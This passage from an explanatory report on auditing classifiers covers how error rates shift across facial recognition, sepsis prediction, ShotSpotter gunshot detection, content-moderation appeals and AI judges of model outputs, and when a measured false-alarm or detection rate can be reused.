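| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

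Because f differs so much between groups, the overall rate also depends on whose faces the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, the laboratory calculated that f would be 34% if all six combinations of ethnicity and gender were equally common, and 13% with the mix in police arrest records.

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold for facial recognition searches after learning of the bias in September 2024. This cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

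The council and the Home Office (the interior ministry) would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says only that, at the police's setting, the algorithm finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. That suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. In the laboratory's table, f at such thresholds ranges from 2.7% to 32.6%, so an outside auditor with the complete test results still couldn't tell what f is in practice.

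The real database is also much larger than the one in the test. The Police National Database has about 19 million custody photos, roughly 100 times as many, and each additional photo is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person in the search. At a threshold of 0.85, f was 0.2% in the test. If each photo carried the same small, independent chance of a false match, f would be about 19% on the full database. This is a rough extrapolation, but a test of another company's software also found a higher false positive rate with a larger watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the laboratory found Corsight's false positive rate was 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 people and 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000. The true positive rate was 89% with both.

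Essex Police, which used the Corsight software, had earlier said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat demographic groups equally. That figure came from a test of a different algorithm, made by NEC. Scores from different algorithms are not directly comparable, and Essex's Corsight system operated at a threshold of 55 on its own scale. University of Cambridge researchers studied the Essex system in 2025. In an experiment with paid actors, it recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at that threshold, far fewer than the 89% recognised in the laboratory.

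The same classifier with the same threshold can have different error rates on different material, because its scores can shift. *ORDER-DR* (2026) describes a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers chose a threshold to catch at least 95% of serious cases. At that threshold, the model caught 94% in a test on the same collection of images and 43% on another collection. Updating a model can also shift its scores.

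### What counts as an error

The way people count errors can change the rate even when the tool, the cases and the threshold are the same. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports on a trial of live facial recognition (LFR) by London's rail police. The system scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match. That was the only alert, according to *Испытание ПО для распознавания лиц полицией провалилось* (2026), an article on the Russian news site CNews. False matches therefore made up less than one in 500,000 of the faces scanned but 100% of the alerts. Neither figure gives t, because calculating it requires the number of people on the watchlist who walked past the cameras.

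Error rates also depend on the unit of counting. Epic's second model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Over a whole hospital stay, a patient with sepsis counts as caught if any score before onset crosses the threshold. By this measure, t at Michigan was 60% and f was 17%. Wong and colleagues also treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis within the next four hours. With the same threshold, t was then 25% and f was 4%. The typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores, so the model had many chances to catch a case or raise a false alarm.

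A chatbot judge's false-alarm rate depends on whether it is measured on messages or on whole conversations. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages will flag about 18% of acceptable 20-message conversations, if its false alarms are independent. An auditor who counts flagged messages but uses a false-alarm rate measured on conversations will dismiss nearly all of the real failures as false alarms.

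Error rates also depend on how a true case is defined. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis with criteria that require a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated does not count as a miss. If the model tends to miss the same patients that doctors miss, its true t is lower than the measured one. The model's alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that later confirmed its predictions, though the rate of sepsis at the four health systems did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. Some definitions are even narrower and count only errors that someone reports, as can happen with gunshot detectors.

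### When a rate carries over

An auditor can reuse t, the share of failures the tool catches, if the tool catches each type of failure at the same rate in the place of measurement and the place of use, and the types occur in the same proportions. The proportions don't matter if the tool catches every type equally well. The same conditions apply to f, the share of acceptable cases the tool wrongly flags, with types of acceptable case in place of types of failure. The tool's version, its threshold, the size of the search, the unit of counting and the definition of an error must also match.

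One of the two rates can meet these conditions when the other does not. At a threshold of 0.90, the Cognitec algorithm produced no false positives for any ethnic group in the laboratory's test. A change in the ethnic mix of searches would therefore not have affected f, but it would have affected t, which ranged from 87% for Black people to 98% for Asian people. The Home Office has chosen a replacement algorithm from Idemia that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. At those settings, the error rates should depend much less on whose faces the police search for, although a test can fail to detect small differences between groups.

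Li distinguishes two senses in which a judge's error rates can be the same for two versions of an AI agent. In the stricter sense, the judge is equally likely to err on either version's work, given the task and whether the agent succeeded. In the looser sense, the overall rates are equal. Neither implies the other. Suppose a new version solves problems whose solutions are hard to recognise as correct. The judge will wrongly flag more of its successes overall, even if it treats the two versions alike on every task. The judge may also err more often on the new version's work for some tasks and less often for others, yet have the same overall rates for both versions. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the overall rates to match, but a match that depends on errors cancelling out can easily disappear when the tasks change.

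Failures can become more or less common without making the error-rate estimates invalid, provided nothing else changes. If twice as many users ask a chatbot for forbidden material, but in the same ways as before, the filter's t and f stay the same. They also stay the same in a calibration set with extra failures, if the auditor draws those at random from all of the system's failures. Failures taken from user complaints would be unsuitable, because users are more likely to notice some kinds than others.

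Whatever makes failures more common often changes what they are like. A specialist hospital sees more patients with a given disease than a family doctor does, and its patients tend to be more severely ill. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses of medical tests, about a third of which showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. Across a 20-point difference in prevalence, that would add roughly 2 to 10 points to f. If failures were far more common in the source study than in the system under audit, the auditor therefore has reason to suspect that the cases also differ in kind.

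If the source study gives a separate rate for each type of case, the auditor can adjust for a different mix. With the filter that catches 95% of blatant and 55% of subtle violations, an auditor who knows that 30% of the chatbot's violations are blatant can calculate the correct t of 67%. But the auditor has to estimate that share from all violations, including those the filter missed. Among the violations the filter catches, 43% are blatant, and using that share would give a t of 72%. The adjustment also assumes that the filter's rate for each type is the same on the new chatbot, and checking this requires labelled cases from that chatbot.

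## What can an audit conclude when errors count only if someone reports them?

A record of reported errors can justify failing a system but never passing it, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. For example, one audit of ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector used by more than 170 towns and cities in 2024, estimated its accuracy at above 97%. In another audit, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of its alerts as shootings.

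ShotSpotter uses outdoor sensors to detect loud bangs. Software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire, and employees of the vendor, SoundThinking, listen to the rest and decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. Precision here is the share of alerts caused by real gunfire. The company advertises a "false positive rate" of 0.5%, but this is a share of alerts, so it is one minus precision, not f.

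### An audit of the complaint record

SoundThinking commissioned Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which recalculated the system's accuracy as 97.42%, 97.70%, 97.82% and 97.63% for the four years. The company sent about 943,000 alerts in that time, and clients reported 0.36% of them as false.

Edgeworth used SoundThinking's own data on alerts, client-reported errors, and what the company concluded about each report. An error therefore counted only if a client reported it and SoundThinking agreed, and an alert that nobody complained about counted as correct.

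False alerts made up only about 15% of the recorded errors in 2022. The rest were shots that the system missed, dismissed as harmless or placed more than 25 metres from the true location. Missed shots may be easier to notice, because a victim or a 911 call can reveal them. A false alert sends officers to an empty street, but they may also find an empty street after a real shooting.

Edgeworth knew that some clients report errors much more often than others, and tested whether this affected its accuracy estimate. It removed the clients that reported least, first the bottom 5% and then the bottom 10%. It also assumed that these clients had reported as often as the client at the 10th percentile and that every extra report was a false alert. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. The lowest result in Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022),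 an earlier report from a sister company, was 96.65%.

These tests would have detected a few large clients that rarely reported errors and so inflated the average, but not under-reporting by all clients, because they compare clients only with one another. Suppose every client reported one in every 50 of its false alerts. The true share of false alerts would be 18% instead of 0.36%, and Edgeworth's tests would have given the same results.

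SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) argues that clients have a reason to report errors because their fees go down if accuracy falls below 90%. But a city that expects a score of 97% gains nothing by reporting one more error, and officers can report a false alert only if they can tell that it was false. Campaign Zero, a group that wants cities to drop ShotSpotter, had said that Chicago reported no false positives for six months in 2021. SoundThinking called the criticism untrue but did not say how many Chicago had reported.

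### What New York's police could confirm

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, instead used what officers found when they reached the scene. An alert counted as a confirmed shooting if there was evidence such as a gun, shell casings, video, a victim, an eyewitness or a 911 call. In June 2023, the results were:

| Officers' finding | Alerts | Share |
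|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unfounded (firecrackers, for example) | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

In the same month, ShotSpotter scored between 90% and 97% on its contract's standard in the city's five boroughs. That standard divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus known misses, so a false alert improves the score. In February 2022, Manhattan had 105 alerts and 30 known misses, which gave a score of 78%. Adding 165 false alerts would have raised it to 90%, the contract's target.

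SoundThinking (2024) replied in a letter to the Comptroller that a lack of evidence of a shooting "isn't evidence of absence". Revolvers don't eject casings, some people shoot from cars or pick up the casings afterwards, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The letter linked to five recordings that the company described as obvious gunfire, all from alerts that police never confirmed. If that description is right, some unconfirmed alerts are real shootings, but the company chose the recordings, so they can't be used to estimate how many.

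The company's logic is sound, and the audit itself kept unfounded and unconfirmed alerts apart, but others have been less careful. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), then-Comptroller Brad Lander said that "false positives" sent police out nearly 87% of the time, a figure that includes every unconfirmed alert. The police department's own spreadsheet makes this mistake easy. The public defenders Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS) obtained its records of 75,266 alerts from 2015 to 2024 and found that it marks 16.57% of them TRUE and the rest FALSE, where FALSE means only that police had not confirmed the alert. Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, repeats a claim that false-positive rates exceed 80% in major cities.

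SoundThinking makes the opposite mistake when it cites the 97% as evidence that virtually every alert is a gunshot. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* criticises a study for treating the lack of a police report as a measure of accuracy, calling this "baseless and misleading", but the lack of an error report is no better a measure.

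### How both figures can be right

Suppose ShotSpotter sends 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are real gunfire. Police find evidence of gunfire for 130 of the real alerts. They trace 50 of the false alerts to fireworks and similar causes, and report 4 of those to the vendor. An audit that counts only the reported errors finds that 99.6% of alerts were correct, while an audit of police findings confirms 13%. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the true figure is 60%. The same counts would also be possible if 200 or 900 of the alerts were real gunfire.

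The unverified alerts are missing data, and an auditor can work out how much difference they could make. If C of N alerts are confirmed, F are known to be false and M are unverified, then

precision = (C + uM) / N

where u is the unknown share of unverified alerts that were real gunfire. If u is 0, precision is C/N, the confirmed share. If u is 1, precision is 1 − F/N, or one minus the share known to be false. For June 2023 the range runs from 13% to 95%. An auditor who knew only about the errors reported to the vendor, and used Edgeworth's 0.36%, would put the top of the range at 99.6%.

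The gap between those upper limits suggests that police may recognise many more false alerts than they report. New York's police judged 5% of alerts unfounded in June 2023, about 14 times the share that clients across the country reported as false. However, the New York figure covers only one month in one city, and June fireworks may have raised it.

Whether the range supports a verdict depends on the share of false alerts the city will accept. If it accepts at most 10%, the June figures cannot show whether the system passes, because the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 87%. If it accepts at most 3%, the 47 unfounded alerts are enough to fail the system that month. The system could pass at a 10% tolerance only if police confirmed at least 90% of alerts. A complaint record contains no confirmations, so it is consistent with zero precision and cannot support a pass at any useful tolerance.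 More alerts would not help either, because the nine years of records that BDS obtained leave 83% of alerts unconfirmed, about the same share as in June.

The choice of figure matters even more when an audit uses it as a premise. An analyst estimating the number of shootings from June's 940 alerts would get 937 using Edgeworth's error share and 122 using the Comptroller's confirmed share.

Even the 13% figure depends on every confirmation being correct. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a matching 911 call, and a caller can mistake a firework for a gunshot just as a sensor can. Leaving out all 89 would lower the bottom of the range to 3.5%, but doing so is probably too strict, since many of those cases may also have had shell casings or a victim.

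### Narrowing the range

Fayetteville, North Carolina, asked Duke University's law school to evaluate its ShotSpotter system. Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*, had records of 975 alerts but could not tell whether the unconfirmed ones were false alarms or shootings that left no evidence. They therefore rightly declined to estimate the system's accuracy from those data.

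An auditor could learn more by thoroughly investigating a random sample of unconfirmed alerts. Officers could return in daylight to look for casings and ask neighbours for video, and independent experts could listen to the recordings. Suppose the auditor had done this for 100 of New York's 771 unconfirmed alerts and found 50 real shootings, 30 false alarms and 20 cases that nobody could resolve. Precision for the month would then be between 54% and 70%, or roughly 46% to 78% after allowing for sampling error. That range is still wide, but much narrower than 13% to 95%.

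The sample has to be random because some alerts are much easier to check than others. In Fayetteville, police found evidence most often when someone had also called 911, so an auditor who investigated only those alerts would probably overestimate precision. The sample should also cover the whole year. BDS found that alerts in New York rise by 200–250% around July 4th and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the confirmation rate drops. Fireworks are the obvious explanation, though police may also have less time to search on those nights.

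Experts who listen to recordings also make mistakes, so the auditor would need to test them on sounds with a known cause. *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article by the head of forensic science at the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, argues that SoundThinking has largely skipped this kind of validation for ShotSpotter itself.

A sample of alerts can't show how much gunfire ShotSpotter misses, because a missed shot produces no alert. Police learn of misses mainly from 911 calls and patrols, but according to SoundThinking's letter, 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported to 911. If police learn of only 20% to 25% of misses, Manhattan's 30 known misses in February 2022 imply 120 to 150 actual ones. Even if all 105 alerts were real, ShotSpotter would then have caught between 41% and 47% of the gunfire, instead of the 78% in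 its contract score.

This calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of unreported gunfire, which may depend on the detector. Edgeworth cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 88% of gunshot incidents go unreported, but Brookings used ShotSpotter data. If an estimate treats every alert without a 911 call as an unreported shooting, false alerts inflate it.

The detector may also reduce the number of people who call. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026), a recent study found that ShotSpotter deterred people in Detroit from reporting gunshots. Fewer calls would mean fewer known misses, so the system's score could rise even if it detected no more gunfire. Instead of relying on calls, an auditor could have police fire test shots at known times and places, but the result would apply only to similar guns and locations.

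New York has kept the system without settling the question. Lander's office returned the contract renewal in February 2025 because of procedural flaws and said the audit had played no part. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million. The NYPD's *ShotSpotter Impact and Use Policy* (2026) describes the system as still in use.

Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in 2024. In a non-binding referendum since then, more than 72% of voters backed a return to gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. The mayor wants to run a pilot first to test the accuracy of the available systems, but has given few details. If the pilot relies on officers to report errors, it will have the same gap as Edgeworth's audit, which did not count unreported errors.

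### Appeals against content moderation

Users' appeals give online platforms a similar record of errors. When a classifier removes a post, the user can appeal, and the platform restores the post if a reviewer finds that it broke no rule. The reversal rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It covers only removals that someone contested, so it is not the classifier's error rate, though it can be mistaken for it.

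Suppose a classifier removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 20% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 290 appeals. If its reviewers make no mistakes, they restore 200 posts. The reversal rate is 69% of appeals, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. A simpler appeal form might raise the two appeal rates to 25% and 5%. The reversal rate would then fall to 36%, with no change in the classifier.

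In general, if a share w of removals are wrong, and users appeal a share a of the wrong removals and a share b of the correct ones, the reversal rate is

aw / (aw + b(1 − w))

This equals w only if a and b are equal, meaning that users with and without a good case are equally likely to appeal.

YouTube's figures for the second quarter of 2020 show how few removals appeals can check. The company removed about 11.4 million videos that quarter, relying more on automated systems because the pandemic kept many human reviewers at home. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and about half of those appeals succeeded, up from a quarter in the previous three months. Successful appeals therefore made up about 1.4% of all removals, and failed appeals made up about the same share. If the removals that nobody appealed are treated as unverified, the share of wrong removals could be anywhere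 from 1.4% to 98.6%. The reversal rate may have risen because the automated systems made more mistakes, or because of a change in who appealed.

The platform also decides the appeals, much as SoundThinking decides whether a reported error was real. If its reviewers tend to uphold the original decision, even the 1.4% is too low. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their reversals and the error rate of their automated tools separately, and an auditor should not accept the reversals in place of the error rate.

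A platform can estimate what share of its removals were wrong by having independent reviewers check a random sample of all removals, whether or not anyone appealed. Neither that sample nor the appeals would include forbidden posts that the classifier missed, so to estimate how many it missed, the reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the posts that stayed up.

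## Can the error rates of an AI judge be reused from one model to the next?

An auditor can safely reuse a judge's error rates for a new model only if the judge errs as often on the new model's outputs as on the old one's. Researchers tested judges on coding agents, customer-service agents and exam answers, and often found that a judge's error rates differed between models. In many of their tests, correcting with the old rates made a comparison between two models less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

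### The case for reuse

Lee and colleagues formally state the assumption behind reuse. The judge must be as likely to accept a correct output in the new test set as in the calibration set, and the same must hold for incorrect outputs. Its verdict may depend on whether the output is correct, but not on which model wrote it. They defend this assumption by arguing that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both sets.

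If the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the new model succeeds much more or less often than the old one, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. Reusing the error rates also saves labels. A developer that releases six versions a year and needs 200 human labels for each calibration would collect 200 labels a year instead of 1,200.

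Their test on real data does not show whether the assumption holds for a new model. They took human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and randomly assigned a tenth of the labelled comparisons to calibration and the rest to testing. Both sets therefore contained answers from the same models. They acknowledge that the length and style of an answer can influence a judge, and models differ in both.

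### How the correction magnifies a difference

Jiapeng Li derives the error that results when the assumption fails. Li's paper, like most others in this section, counts a success as the positive case, whereas t and f describe the judge's flags on failures and acceptable outputs, but J is the same under both conventions.

Suppose the judge accepts a share A of the old version's good outputs and a share B of its bad ones, so that J = A − B. If the new version succeeds at a rate p and the judge treats its outputs in the same way, the judge accepts a share B + Jp of them. Now suppose that it actually accepts ΔA more of the new version's good outputs and ΔB more of its bad ones. The acceptance rate then changes by

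δ = ΔA × p + ΔB × (1 − p)

The auditor knows only the old rates, so the correction subtracts B and divides by J:

(B + Jp + δ − B) / J = p + δ/J

The estimate is therefore wrong by δ/J. Since J is below 1 for any imperfect judge, this is always larger than δ itself.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of the good outputs from both versions, but 20% of the old version's bad outputs and 30% of the new one's. Half of each version's outputs are good, so neither version is better. The judge accepts 55% of the old outputs and 60% of the new ones, so the raw comparison is off by 5 points. J on the old version is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Correcting both scores with the old version's error rates gives the old version its true 50% but gives the new version 57.1%, so the corrected comparison is off by 7.1 points.

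The correction does better when the versions differ widely in quality. If the new version succeeds 80% of the time, the judge accepts 78% of its outputs. The true gap between the versions is then 30 points, but the raw gap is only 23 because an imperfect judge shrinks real differences. The correction reverses this shrinkage and gives a gap of 32.9 points. When two versions are nearly equal in quality, as successive releases of one product often are, there is little shrinkage to reverse, and the correction mainly enlarges δ.

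### Successive versions of coding agents

Li measured this problem on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the project's own tests determine whether the patch works. The study covers 250 issues and 35 public submissions, which all used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models or settings. Li chose 20 pairs of adjacent releases, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, before collecting any verdicts. Three AI judges read each issue and patch, without the test results, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts before the end, so Li left it out of the main analysis.

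If a judge's errors do not depend on the agent, its verdicts on the failed patches for one issue should not depend on which agent wrote them, and the same holds for the successful patches. Li shuffled the verdicts within each of these groups 9,999 times for each judge. All three judges failed the test, because their real verdicts varied more between agents than the shuffled verdicts ever did. Depending on the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95% of failed patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69%.

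Li then corrected each new version's results with the judge's error rates on the previous version:

| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Average error of raw comparison | Average error with old version's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

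Overall, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

Sampling error in the old rates also contributes. These rates come from at most 250 patches, and the correction enlarges their sampling error too by dividing it by J, which was typically between 0.19 and 0.38 for these judges. Li therefore simulated judges that had the same error rates for every agent. Using the old rates multiplied the average error by 1.7 for the simulated judges and by 5.2 for the real ones. The increase also varied between judges. On the 87% of patches that all four judges graded, the error with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

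The raw verdicts were not reliable enough for a release decision either. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge's interval showed an improvement that the software tests did not confirm. One upgrade of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of issues solved by −0.4 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 4.4. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed an improvement of 9.6 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 16.0.

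*GAUGE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a comparison of 25 agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. Opus 4.8, used as the judge, ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of the pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 points. Judges almost always ranked pairs with wider gaps correctly. Some of the mistakes on close pairs reflect noise in the measured success rates, so the judge's true error rate on these pairs may be lower than 31%.

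### Judges miss more of a stronger agent's failures

In Li's study, the judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failed patches for the same issues from the other half. Li later repeated the test on eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, and found a gap of 18 to 28 points between the top four and the bottom four.

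This means that t tends to fall as the agent improves. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, so f tends to fall too. Rates measured on an older, weaker version will then both be too high, and both errors make false assurance more likely.

Between 22% and 80% of each agent's patches failed in these tests, so errors in t mattered a lot. In a safety audit, failures may be rare and errors in t matter less, but with a weak judge they can still change the verdict. Suppose the judge catches 45% of the old version's failures and 25% of the new version's (t), and flags 15% of acceptable outputs from both (f). If the new version fails 8% of the time, the judge flags 15.8% of its outputs. Using the old rates, the auditor estimates a failure rate of 2.7% and passes the system at a 5% tolerance. If f had also fallen by one percentage point, the estimate would have been below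 zero, an impossible value that would have warned the auditor.

Nobody has established why the pattern occurs. One idea was that stronger agents' failures are near misses that look like solutions. Li expected judges to accept more failures on tasks that other agents had solved. This was true of web tasks, but the opposite was true of coding issues. Another idea was that an agent's confident closing message misleads the judge. Li randomly varied whether the judge saw that message, and the share of failed patches that each judge accepted changed by less than 1.5 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain.

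The software tests are an imperfect standard. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of the patches with access to the maintainers' solution. Its verdict differed from the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. These disagreements were no more common for stronger agents, so they don't explain the pattern, but no human reviewer has checked the labels. Another limitation is that the OpenHands follow-up used the same 250 issues.

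Evidence from web agents is more favourable to reuse. On AgentRewardBench, a collection of web tasks with expert labels, Li detected error rates that depended on the agent for only 5 of 14 AI judges. Using one agent's rates to correct another's results raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points, a much smaller increase than on coding issues. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) tested calibration on the same benchmark, using an agent left out of the calibration data. Calibration reduced the average squared error of the success predictions in all eight tests.

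That result supports reuse, but on an easier problem than the one auditors face. The uncalibrated predictions were plain yes-or-no labels, which incur the full penalty whenever they are wrong, so replacing them with moderate probabilities can help even if the probabilities fit the new agent poorly. An auditor needs much more accuracy to tell whether one agent fails 3 percentage points less often than another.

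### Corrections that point the wrong way

The customer-service part of Li's study shows that a judge can favour the wrong agent. Four judges graded 1,240 conversations from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline or shop requests, and all four judges' errors depended on which agent they were grading. According to the benchmark's records, GPT-4o's success rate on shop tasks was 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but one judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead.

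The written policy for these tasks forbids an agent to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this about seven times in a typical successful shop conversation, and GPT-4o did it about once in every two such conversations. The benchmark doesn't enforce the rule because it checks only the final state of the database. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, cited the rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The judge was arguably right by the written policy, but its definition of failure differed from the benchmark's in a way that affected Claude far more than GPT-4o. When Li used the judge's error rates on one agent to correct its results for the other, the average error on shop tasks was 46 points.

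Fiedler found an equally clear reversal with two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B in mathematics and biology. Gemma was slightly more accurate in both subjects. The gaps below are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers | True gap | Raw gap | Gap with shared error rates |
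|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

All eight estimated gaps have the wrong sign, and none of their 95% intervals includes zero.

The shared correction couldn't help because it can enlarge the gap between two models but never reverse its sign. If the auditor uses one pair of error rates for both models, the correction subtracts the same number from both acceptance rates. That number cancels when the auditor compares them, leaving the raw gap divided by J. Dividing Fiedler's raw gaps by the judges' J on Qwen's answers reproduces the last column almost exactly.

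With separate error rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but in biology its intervals were too wide to use. For Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Methods that adjust each model's score directly, using labels on its own answers, got the sign of the gap right in biology, although they estimated it at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends comparing J on the two models before sharing error rates. In biology, this comparison would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the values of J were within sampling error of each other, yet the shared correction still produced a gap that did not exist. One reason is that J can match when the error rates differ. For example, if a judge accepts 5 points more of one model's good answers and 5 points more of its bad ones, J is unchanged, but δ is 5 points. An auditor should therefore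 compare both error rates. This requires labels from both models, so, as Fiedler points out, reuse saves less labeling.

### New prompts and new subjects

Error rates can shift even when the models stay the same. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) used six kinds of prompt to ask six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. An automatic scorer marked each response that made an unsupported claim. The scorer's error rate f ranged from 2.6% with one kind of prompt to 33.3% with another, even though its overall F1, a common summary of precision and sensitivity, was a respectable 0.916.

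By the scorer's labels, the models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often after a prompt expressing confidence in their knowledge than after a neutral one. By the reference labels, the difference was only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The reference labels came from another language model, and the highest value of f was estimated from only 21 acceptable answers, so the exact range of f is uncertain. The comparison of the two prompts is more reliable because it uses 300 matched cases for each.

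Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested reuse across subjects such as mathematics, summarisation and programming. They worked with the probability that a judge assigns to an answer being correct, rather than with t and f. Eight judges graded answers in eight subjects, and the researchers fitted an adjustment to each judge's probabilities in one subject and applied it to another. The harm rate is the share of these 448 transfers that left the probabilities less accurate than if nobody had adjusted them:

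| Adjustment | Labels from the new subject | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter adjustment from one other subject | 0 | 34% |
| One-parameter adjustment from all other subjects | 0 | 17% |
| One-parameter adjustment from the new subject | 16 | 9% |

The last two methods improved the probabilities by about the same amount on average, but using 16 local labels halved the risk of making them worse. The answers came from a very small model, and each subject had only 40 questions. The methods ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the test with a second small model.

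Sixteen labels are enough to choose one parameter, but too few to measure t and f precisely. If eight of the 16 cases were failures and the judge caught seven of them, the 95% interval for t would run from about 47% to nearly 100%.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether a simpler measure, the gap in accuracy between two subjects, could warn that an adjustment will not transfer. The gap was only weakly related to whether the transfer helped. They prove that no method can guarantee good probabilities in a new subject without either labels from that subject or further assumptions, because two subjects can look the same in every other respect and differ in which answers are correct. The same problem affects error rates, because a judge's flag rate on a new model is compatible with many combinations of θ, t and f.

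### What re-scoring old outputs certifies

Many teams keep a fixed set of outputs with human labels, often called an anchor set, and have the judge grade it again from time to time. This helps them detect changes in the judge, which its provider may update without notice. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) turns this practice into a formal monitor. The outputs and labels never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between its scores and the human labels.

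When Yitao Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the monitor identified a change in the judge in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed the effect of a stricter grading prompt in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

But a fixed set contains no outputs from the new model. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 20% of the old version's bad outputs and 30% of the new one's. Re-scoring the old outputs would give the same 20% every time. Jiapeng Li argues that a clean result shows that the judge is stable but not that it is right about new outputs.

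Stable scores on the fixed set can support a wrong conclusion. Under the monitor's rule, the system has become worse if scores on live outputs fall while scores on the fixed set do not. Suppose a new version gives equally good answers in a style that the judge scores lower. The live scores fall, the fixed-set scores do not change, and the team withdraws a sound version. To detect this error, the team needs human labels on the new version's own outputs.

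### When fresh labels mislead

Labels on the new model's outputs can also mislead an auditor who uses them to test a checker on failures it was never meant to catch. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied tasks with more than one requirement, each scored by a separate checker. A "policy" is the model in training, and a "verifier" is a checker. In one test, a model had to solve school mathematics problems and put the final answer in a box. One checker scored only the format.

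Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98% and the success rate from 30% to 65%. Before training, 16% of the failures were boxed but wrong, and afterwards 96% were. The format checker's AUROC for separating successes from all failures fell from 0.92 to 0.51, which is about chance. The checker could still separate successes from unboxed answers, with an AUROC of 0.995, but the model now rarely left an answer unboxed.

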